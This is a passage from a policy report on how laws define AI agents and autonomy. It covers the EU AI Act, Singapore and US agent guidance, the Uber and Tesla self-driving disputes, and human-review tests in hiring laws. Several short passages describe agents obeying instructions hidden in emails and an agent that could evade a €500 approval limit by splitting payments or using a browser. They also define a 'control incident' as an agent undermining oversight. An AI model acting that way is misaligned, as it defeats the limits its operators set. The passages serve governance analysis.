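These levels show where a person has to confirm an action, one of the controls that Osmond and Jego want regulators to inspect. The two define autonomy as the absence of a confirmation step between the model's output and the action. An agent with two tools can require confirmation for only one of them, so even by this definition autonomy comes in degrees. Osmond and Jego also use levels, warning that regulators who define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" will exempt dangerous "Level 3" agents.

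Agents also differ in more than autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality. An AI research assistant that works alone for hours and writes a report may score higher than the wholesaler's agent on everything except efficacy. A law that used a single scale of how "agentic" a system is might therefore regulate the research assistant more strictly than the wholesaler's agent, which spends money.

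The structural test is better for deciding whether a law covers a system, because an inspector can check whether a model has a loop and tools. Once a system is covered, the graded accounts are more useful for deciding how strict the duties should be. Developers accept that degree matters, at least for security. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, told NIST in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that greater autonomy in decisions and tool use increases the potential scope and impact of security errors.

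### Two views of the AI Act

*AI Agents Under EU Law* defends the EU's decision not to define "agent". It argues that lawmakers chose a functional, technology-neutral definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) so that they would not have to keep updating it. Agents meet every element of that definition, and the further duties that apply depend on the field they work in, what they do and whose rights they affect. A provider should therefore start by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and need not worry about whether the product is "agentic".

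The European Commission agrees that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. Lawmakers deliberately made the Act technology-neutral, but they cannot have weighed the particular risks of agents because they negotiated it before agents were in wide use.

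Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). It seems to capture them, because the Act's open-ended list of outputs includes decisions that influence virtual environments, and a request to transfer €480 is clearly one of those.

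Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Regulating AI Agents*. They accept that most agents are AI systems, but argue that the Act's duties suit products with a stable purpose and clearly separate roles for the companies involved. The heaviest duties, for example, depend largely on a system's intended purpose, which works for some parts of the wholesaler example but not others.

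| What the agent does | Main consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No high-risk duties |
| Exchanges emails with suppliers' staff | The staff must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Ranks job applications because a manager asked it to | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Rejects job applicants while tidying the inbox, though nobody asked | Unclear, because nobody intended this use |

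Defenders of the Act can explain the first three rows without defining "agent", because the duties differ according to whom the same software affects. The last row supports the critics. The Act classifies systems by the use their providers intended, but by granting solution autonomy, the wholesaler let the agent choose means that might amount to a regulated use.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would narrow this gap. They would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly and consistently excludes high-risk uses in its contracts and instructions as well as its terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This rule would be harder to evade, but it could make an ordinary office assistant high-risk because its provider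 forgot to exclude its use in recruitment.

The invoice fraud could cost the wholesaler a lot of money, but paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and neither is running a shop. In experiments that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Anthropic's model Claude managed office vending machines. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Adding a definition of "agent" to Article 3 would not have brought either use under the high-risk rules. Lawmakers would need to add a duty, such as one to limit how much a system can spend without approval.

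Even where the high-risk rules apply, they can be hard to use. They require an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easy to measure for image recognition but much harder to define for ranking job applicants.

### Who is responsible for the agent

Osmond and Jego overstate the problem in arguing that the Act's division between providers and deployers "collapses" when a company runs somebody else's model in a loop and gives it access to a live database. The model's developer remains the provider of the model. The wholesaler built the agent and put it into use under its own name, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer.

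If the wholesaler had bought a finished agent for paying invoices and then used it to rank applicants, the amended Article 25(2) would make the wholesaler the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give targeted technical access. It could avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that customers should not adapt the product for high-risk uses, which would leave the wholesaler with a provider's duties but no help from the original provider.

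The roles are thus clearer than the critics suggest, but one company may need knowledge that another holds. The model's developer may know how often the model obeys instructions hidden in emails, while only the wholesaler knows that the agent can move money. Reed and colleagues argue that no one in such a supply chain knows all the risks, because companies keep what they know confidential, may not realise that they have created a risk, or may create one only when their products interact. They propose keeping the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, but giving developers and intermediaries duties that match their knowledge and control.

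Even the names of the roles cause confusion. In the Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that uses a system. Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user" and apply "deployer" to an intermediary that adapts the model.

The Act's assessment of autonomy may also come before much of that autonomy exists. The European Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can determine whether it is classed as a systemic risk. But the wholesaler adds the tools and permissions after the developer has sold access to the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly addresses this by calling for developers of the most capable models to test them inside larger systems with tools. Developers still cannot test every combination that customers will build.

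### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations that use agents, not a set of rules for models or for whatever counts as "agentic". It separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what it is permitted to do, from its autonomy in deciding when and how to do it. The wholesaler could reduce the agent's action-space by letting it read emails but not send them, and its autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure to follow.

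Under the framework, organisations should consider what range of actions an agent can take, whether those actions are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. It also recommends regular audits of whether that approval still works, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right and may stop reading what they approve.

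A poorly chosen checkpoint gives little protection. If the wholesaler's agent needs approval only for transfers above €500 and can make forty transfers a day, it can spend €20,000 a day without approval. It could also avoid approval for a €2,000 invoice by paying it in four instalments. A limit on the daily total would close both gaps.

The framework itself points to a harder case, the "computer use" agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do anything a person could do on that computer. If the wholesaler gave it a browser logged in to the bank, it could bypass the transfer tool and its €500 limit. Rules that depend on a list of tools work badly for a tool this general.

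*Towards Agentic AI Governance* found no other dedicated framework for agentic AI when it reviewed the field, but another soon followed. On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on the use and development of AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

Twelve days later, Singapore updated its own framework, which was only four months old. The new version added practices for multi-agent systems and agents bought from other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It drew on feedback from more than sixty companies, as MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports. Because the guidance is voluntary, it is easy to revise that quickly, but nobody has to follow it.

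### US standards and a change of name

The US government has also relied on voluntary measures. NIST limited its January request for information by what agents do as well as how they are built. It asked for comments on agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and excluded chatbots not set up to act autonomously. The wholesaler's agent qualifies because it sends money, but a version that could only summarise emails for an employee probably would not.

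In February the institute launched a programme of voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research, described in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Respondents to the January request widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, 2026). They wanted help from government, including practical guidance, shared information and standards. Part of the standards work concerns how an agent proves its identity and what it is then allowed to do, the subject of a NIST series that includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). A bank could use an identity management system to recognise the wholesaler's agent and enforce its limits without deciding how autonomous the agent is.

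By October the official vocabulary had changed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers "super intelligence (SI) agents". Its definition is close to January's, with a generative "SI" model in place of a generative AI model. It still refers to scaffolding software, tools and discretionary actions. It sets no capability threshold, though the new name suggests a much narrower category, because people ordinarily use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than humans. Townsend's trade-press article, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026), kept the term "AI agents".

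The document's definition of an incident is more useful than its definition of an agent. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. This definition does not require anyone to be hurt, unlike California's test for loss of control. Notifying the government is one of the ten recommended practices, all of which are voluntary.

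### Whether the missing definition has delayed any rule

None of these measures is known to have waited for an agreed definition. Singapore published its framework while admitting that there was no consensus. The Chinese guidelines appeared even though Chinese publications had used several competing terms for "agent", as DigiChina's *Lexicon* documents. US senators have proposed a registry of agents and liability for their developers while the terminology is still unsettled. Officials may have abandoned other proposals because they could not define the subject, without ever announcing them.

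It is also a fairly easy test, because most of the measures are voluntary and a vague term does little harm when no one can be fined for misreading it. The senators' liability bill would be a harder test, because a company facing criminal charges would have a strong reason to argue that its product was not an agent.

The best-documented delay affecting agents is the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, which include the wholesaler's recruitment duties. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) attributes the postponement to unfinished standards and guidance. The Council of the EU lists the support measures that the Commission wanted in place first, and a definition of "agent" was not among them.

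The lack of a definition has nevertheless made official advice less precise. The European Commission writes that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose AI model, and explains that it is hard to be more exact because the law does not define the term. It also calls its views on agents preliminary because the technology is new and changing quickly. Its final transparency guidelines include wording on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*.

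## Definitions that turn on whether a human is involved

Lawmakers have not settled what an AI agent is, but those who write laws on self-driving cars and automated decisions have had to define autonomy for years. Most have written laws that apply only when people play little or no part in the driving or the decision. Russia similarly excludes any system with an operator from its definition of an autonomous weapon. Testing for human involvement fits the ordinary meaning of "autonomous", but it means a company can avoid the law by adding a person to the process.

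Suppose a law covers software that rejects job applicants without human involvement, and a retailer's software rejects 400 an hour. If the retailer pays a recruiter $40 an hour to confirm the rejections, she has nine seconds for each, and avoiding the law costs ten cents per applicant. If nobody checks whether a person is involved, the retailer may need only a policy document stating that staff make the final decision.

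As with the delivery robots, an employer that falls outside the law by having a person supervise its software is not gaming the law if the supervision is real. It is also not gaming the law if lawmakers meant to exempt supervised software. Some employers don't know how much a person must do before the law stops applying.

### The levels of driving automation

Most rules on self-driving cars rely on a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. The scale, set out in its standard J3016, divides driving between the human and the system.

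| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | If the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when asked |
| 4 | System | System | System, within set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

For regulation, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road from the human. The levels describe how the manufacturer designed the car to be used, not how well it drives. A car that covers 50,000 miles without a mistake is still Level 2 if the manufacturer designed the system for a driver who watches the road.

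Even officials have confused a system's reliability with its level of automation. International Business Times quotes a California Department of Motor Vehicles memo saying that Tesla would need to reach one or two million miles per driver interaction to move above Level 2. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels, contains no such threshold.

### Uber's monitored cars

California passed its law on autonomous vehicles in 2012. The Vehicle Code (as reproduced by LegiScan) defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The definition excludes driver-assistance systems, such as lane keeping and automatic braking, that cannot drive without a person's control or monitoring. Companies testing autonomous vehicles need a permit and must report accidents.

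The statute's definition covered only cars that need no human monitoring. Developers put a person in a test car because they don't yet trust the system to drive alone, so a car that needs testing may not meet the definition. Yet the statute required a test driver to monitor the car.

In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco, without a permit, in self-driving Volvos with a "safety driver" behind the wheel. Uber's Anthony Levandowski argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars were not autonomous because they could not drive without monitoring. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which the DMV allowed on the road without a permit, and said the company could not "in good conscience" accept regulation "for something we are not doing".

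The DMV's chief counsel had already told Uber that it was operating illegally, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. Two days later, in *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, the state's lawyers, Neri and Tigno (2016), threatened to seek an injunction and pointed out that 20 other companies had obtained permits. Fortune (2016) reported that those companies included Google, Ford and Tesla and had 130 test cars between them.

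On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the paperwork did not mark them as test vehicles. Uber stopped its pilot the same day (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). It moved the cars to Arizona, but by March 2017 it was applying for a California permit (Fortune, 2017, *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California*). The state got Uber to apply without a court deciding what "autonomous" meant.

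Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, called Uber's reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in *Uber must follow California's laws*. On that reading, the testing requirements would have applied to no test vehicle. He had pointed out the flaw when Nevada drafted the rules that California copied. Techdirt's *Uber And California DMV Fight Over Definition Of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) took Uber's side, arguing that the DMV should apply the plain language of its rules evenly and might be expanding them after the fact.

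Smith has the better argument, because legislators are unlikely to have written detailed rules for test drivers and intended them to apply to nobody. But the flaw was real, and competitors' test cars also had drivers, so Uber did not put them in its cars to escape the law. The sign of gaming is that Uber offered the cars to passengers as self-driving but told the DMV they were no different from cars with driver assistance. Its motive is less clear. The DMV said it could issue a permit within 72 hours of a completed application, so the permit itself was a small burden, and Levandowski denied that Uber wanted to avoid reporting accidents.

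The rules were still needed when a person was behind the wheel. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

### Tesla's city-driving feature

California closed the gap Uber had used. By 2020, its testing rules covered vehicles that perform the whole driving task but need a test driver to supervise them continuously (California DMV, 2020). The rules still excluded driver assistance systems that could not drive on a sustained basis without "constant control or active monitoring", so a company could avoid the rules by classifying an unfinished system as driver assistance.

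In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a city-street driving feature from the package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". That November it told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to hazards such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In December it added that the feature would remain at Level 2 even after release to all customers, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Meanwhile Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling investors that the technology would turn customers' cars into robotaxis.

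In the December letter, which Electrek quotes, Tesla said it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility" for the entire driving task to the system. Who holds that responsibility is the correct test under J3016. The test also means that Tesla could keep improving the software indefinitely without leaving Level 2, as long as it kept telling drivers to watch the road.

The California DMV initially accepted that its autonomous vehicle rules did not apply to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In January 2022 it told a state senator that it was "revisiting" this opinion (Jackson, *California is revisiting its opinion not to regulate Tesla's Full Self-Driving software*). Its reasons included videos of dangerous use and open federal investigations. If the DMV had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual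 control (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022, *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test*). The state also publishes data on how often self-driving systems disengage.

Smith distinguished Uber from Tesla in 2016, partly because Tesla did not then call its cars self-driving. He changed his mind in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022). He separates the level at which a developer thinks its system can work today, which he calls functional, from the level the developer hopes to reach, which he calls aspirational. Tesla's feature was functionally at Level 2, but its name and the label "beta" showed that Tesla was testing something more ambitious. Musk had said a public beta was necessary because Tesla could not test every hardware configuration internally. Tesla also told the customers it selected to supervise the software closely,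 much as the law requires of test drivers.

Smith also notes that later versions of J3016 call it "incorrect" to classify a feature as driver assistance just because on-road testing requires supervision. California's rules still referred to an older version without that sentence.

Tesla's case is closer to gaming the rules than Uber's, because for several years Tesla described its product one way to customers and another way to the regulator, while thousands of unpaid drivers helped to develop it. Still, Level 2 accurately described how people had to use the software, and telling them to stop watching would have been far worse. The DMV's hesitation suggests that the rules were also unclear. A company that believed its product would always need a driver could have classified it the same way in good faith.

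### What the "Autopilot" ruling changed

California also prohibits describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. The Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group, cited this rule in a complaint that the name "Autopilot" made Tesla owners drive less carefully. The DMV later brought a case over both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that the department had known of the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

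An administrative law judge rejected that defence, finding that the name Autopilot followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). The advertising had also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" instead of suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

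Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling.

The ruling brought Tesla's advertising closer to the cars' legal classification but did not change that classification. It also strengthened Tesla's position on permits. The DMV found the names misleading because the cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles, and Tesla had been telling the agency the same thing since 2020.

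A company can also keep a product name in one market after a regulator objects to it in another. Tesla switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. In November an American advertisement featured a 93-year-old, although the fine print still requires an attentive driver. Osmonbekov (2026) observes in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the people who most need such a feature may be the least able to supervise it. Some owners use the feature for 95% of their trips and remain legally in control, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

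### California's new test

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains a much better answer to both Uber and Tesla. A person who monitors the car "shall not affect" whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The rules define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5, so they now include Smith's aspirational level. They also refer to the 2021 version of J3016.

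To determine the level of automation, the department may now rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media, instead of having to accept the manufacturer's claim. Musk's public promises could therefore become evidence about what Tesla designed its software to do.

Another change affects tests by customers. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for the proposed rules described a test vehicle as one operated "solely by the manufacturer" for testing. That wording would have excluded cars driven by their owners, and the adopted definition omits it.

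Tesla could still argue that a design goal is not enough, because the new definition of an autonomous vehicle also requires it to be "capable of operating" without control or monitoring. The rules dropped the old exclusion for driver assistance, but Tesla could point to a similar one in the statute, which the DMV cannot repeal. It could also say that ordinary owners are travelling, not testing. Nobody has reported a DMV decision to reclassify the feature under these rules.

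The California DMV has meanwhile made one of the duties at stake lighter for everyone by dropping disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably and lead a test driver to take over.

The classification now also matters for taxi-like services, which a different state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates. Tesla has told the commission that all its current ride-hailing vehicles in California operate at Level 2, with a person in the driver's seat. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, proposed that Level 2 services file the same quarterly reports as autonomous services with drivers. Tesla (2025) objected that this would "conflate distinct technologies" and produce data of little value. Uber, which in 2016 had called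 its cars no different from Tesla's, asked the commission to separate driver assistance clearly from full autonomy and to regulate how companies market it. All three companies have a commercial interest in how these services are classified.

### Rules that cover both sides of the line

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash data without settling which cars are autonomous. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving either automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it still covers crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

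The level still affects how many crashes a company must report. According to Tesla's filing to the commission, a crash involving a Level 2 system must be reported if it involves a death, an injury treated in hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. If automated driving was in use, companies must also report less serious crashes.

The order has produced information that California's permit system did not. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data show driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar filing about a crash in Missouri. Tesla redacted parts of both filings, so the public learns that the software was on but much less about what it did.

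Federal investigators can also investigate a feature whatever its label, because their powers over safety defects cover every car. In a letter about the city-driving feature, NHTSA (2021) wrote that "despite Tesla's characterization of FSD as 'beta'", people were using it on public roads. In 2024, NHTSA investigated the same product even though it accepted that it was driver assistance, calling it a "partial automation system".

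Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The test therefore still depends on human involvement, and a Tesla that a driver must supervise would fail it.

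But the Act changes what a company gains by keeping a human monitor in the car. In California, classifying a car as autonomous mainly brings permit and reporting requirements, which give companies a reason to stay at Level 2. In Britain, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving. Once it does, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, and a company becomes responsible for the car's behaviour. Ministers can also reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles. The Act makes it an offence to misuse those terms or to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. If a maker requires a human to monitor the car, its customers remain legally responsible for the driving, and the maker has to tell them so.

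In theory, this gives companies much less reason to describe a product in two ways, but it is untested because the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act also does less about unfinished systems, because a company that neither seeks authorisation nor claims to sell a self-driving car stays largely under ordinary driving law.

The table applies these rules to the two disputed products.

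| Rule | Uber's 2016 test cars | Tesla's city-driving feature in customers' cars |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2012 statute | Disputed; the DMV said yes | Disputed; the DMV first said no |
| California's testing rules, 2020 | Covered | Not covered, if it is only driver assistance |
| California's rules, April 2026 | Covered | Arguable, on the basis of its design goal |
| Federal crash reporting | Would be covered | Covered for serious crashes |
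| UK Act of 2024 | Not self-driving while monitored | Not self-driving; makers may not market it as such |

### New York's law on hiring software

When software helps make decisions about people, the human's role is harder to observe than a driver's. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers that use such a tool must commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

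The city's consumer and worker protection department interpreted the phrase narrowly. Its rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. If a retailer gives equal weight to a software score and an interview score, the tool falls outside the law.

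Two scores with equal weight can still have unequal influence. Suppose the retailer adds the two scores, each out of ten. Interviewers give almost everyone a seven or an eight, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the software's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. If the two scores are unrelated, the software accounts for 2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 0.5²), or about 96%, of the variation in the totals. The law does not apply, even though the software almost entirely determines who gets the job.

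The best-known evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit.

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and one that decides they are not has nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is ignoring the law, uses no such software, or has recruiters who really make the decisions. The researchers call this "null compliance" and do not claim that it is mass evasion, though it looks like it.

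The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If a tenth did, about 39 should have published audits, and the 18 reports found would mean 46% complied. If half did, the rate would be 9%. The students may also have missed some audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits between July 2023 and early November 2024, but had great difficulty locating them.

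The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 provides stronger evidence that some employers broke the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the city's handling of complaints and its compliance reviews. Weak enforcement may explain missing audits just as well as the definition does.

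Few applicants could complain. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The penalties were also small, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Judging by that headline, some employers responded by using less of the software, which is a legitimate way to fall outside the law's scope.

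New York officials deliberately narrowed the law, employers could in good faith find its test hard to apply, and some employers probably violated it. The record does not show how many kept the same tool and changed only the human's stated role. To find out, inspectors would need to compare how much weight an employer gave the software's output before and after the law took effect.

### California narrows its privacy rules

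California's privacy agency narrowed its test while drafting its rules on automated decisions. Its 2024 proposal covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for instance by supplying a key factor in a person's decision. Businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the cost and reach of the rules. The version the agency adopted in 2025 covers only technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decisions, and companies already using it have until January 2027 to comply.

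This narrowing was deliberate and public, and it happened before anyone had to comply. But the agency also tried to prevent nominal supervision. Under the final rules, a human is involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who confirms a rejection every nine seconds would probably fail this test, because nine seconds is too short to analyse an application.

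The rules thus still let employers avoid regulation by involving a human, but make doing so more expensive. An employer whose recruiters spend ten minutes on each application can fall outside the rules even if the software's recommendation influences nearly every decision. Applicants then depend on how well the recruiters resist that influence.

### Colorado changes its law before it starts

Colorado began with a much broader test. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome, so having a human reviewer did not exempt a system.

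The law never took effect in that form. The legislature moved its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Musk's company xAI then sued, the federal government joined the suit, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the xAI case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

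The new law covers automated tools that process personal data and "materially influence" a consequential decision. Byte Back (2026) describes this standard as narrower than "substantial factor" and notes that the law excludes systems that process only de-identified or publicly available information. As summarized in Particle News' *Colorado narrows AI law and replaces 2024 rules with decision-focused framework*, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and ranks, scores or recommends, among other things. Most hiring software does this, so the narrower wording may make only a modest difference for hiring tools.

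Colorado's legislature cut the duties much more than the scope. The old law required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and the new one requires neither, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026), companies must instead tell people about the tool, explain adverse decisions, let people correct their data and offer "meaningful human review".

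The delay of eleven months beyond the Colorado Act's original date cannot be explained by people gaming the law, because it had not yet started. Legislators had tried to amend the Act over two years and three sessions. Polis had signed it with "reservations", and attempts to change it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill attracted broad bipartisan support when the legislature dropped the heaviest duties. Compromise became easier once the duties were lighter, even though the new scope still depends on a vague adverb, which fits the view that the duties drove the dispute.

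According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to issue rules clarifying what "materially influence" means. The law takes effect the same day, so companies may have no time to act on the rules.

The table applies the tests to a retailer that hires in three different ways.

| Rule | Software rejects applicants by itself | Recruiter confirms each rejection in nine seconds | Recruiter weighs the score equally with an interview and a work test |
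|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Covered if she considers nothing else | Not covered |
| California's 2024 draft | Covered | Covered | Covered if the score is a key factor |
| California's final rules | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered if her review is real |
| Colorado, 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

### Which repairs have worked

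Federal crash reporting has worked best so far, because Tesla reports fatal crashes whether or not anyone considers its cars autonomous. It works partly because it requires little of companies. A regulator can ask makers of both autonomous and driver-assistance systems to report a death, but it could not sensibly require a test permit from everyone whose car has lane keeping. However, the federal reporting order has not prevented Tesla from withholding the most useful details.

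California's clarification about test drivers also seems to have worked for cars like Uber's. Companies kept applying for permits, and no major developer is known to have repeated Uber's argument. The threat to registrations may have mattered as much as the wording, since Uber gave in before the DMV clarified the definition. Whether the 2026 rules can cover customers' cars will depend on whether the DMV uses its new power to classify those cars against the manufacturer's wishes.

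Controls on names have done less. California took more than seven years after the 2018 complaint to get one word removed from advertisements in the state, and the same legal rules still apply to the cars. The British version could do better because it connects the name to authorisation and to responsibility for the driving.

Colorado has the most promising idea for decisions about people. When a law's coverage depends on whether a human was involved, a company benefits from claiming that one was. The new Colorado law instead requires the company to provide a human review if an applicant asks for one after an adverse decision. The review may still be poor, but providing it doesn't exempt the company from the rest of the law.

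To apply California's definition, inspectors will need to measure real human involvement. They could start with the time spent on each application, but staff can leave a page open without reading it. They could also check how often recruiters overturn the software's recommendations, but a low rate may mean careless reviewers or accurate software. An inspector could learn more by having the employer add 100 deliberately wrong rejections to the queue. A recruiter who catches 80 of them, rather than two, is exercising judgement.

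New York City could make compliance with its law easier to check without changing the definition. Employers that use hiring software but consider it outside the law currently publish nothing. If the city required them to file a short statement saying which tool they use, how much weight they give its output and why they think it is exempt, inspectors would have a list of claims to check.

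## Whether functional definitions are harder to game

The retailer in the hiring example could leave a law's scope by paying a recruiter ten cents per applicant. Many other features that lawmakers use to define AI are just as easy to change. A company can rename a product, rewrite the document that states its purpose, or swap one statistical technique for another. Supporters of functional definitions argue that capabilities are harder to give up because customers pay for them. If a law covers models that can write software, a developer can escape it by removing that ability, but then programmers will stop buying the model.

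The usual objection to functional definitions is that officials cannot observe a capability directly. They see a test result, which a company may be able to change without changing the product. If so, a functional definition would only lead companies to game the test instead of the design.

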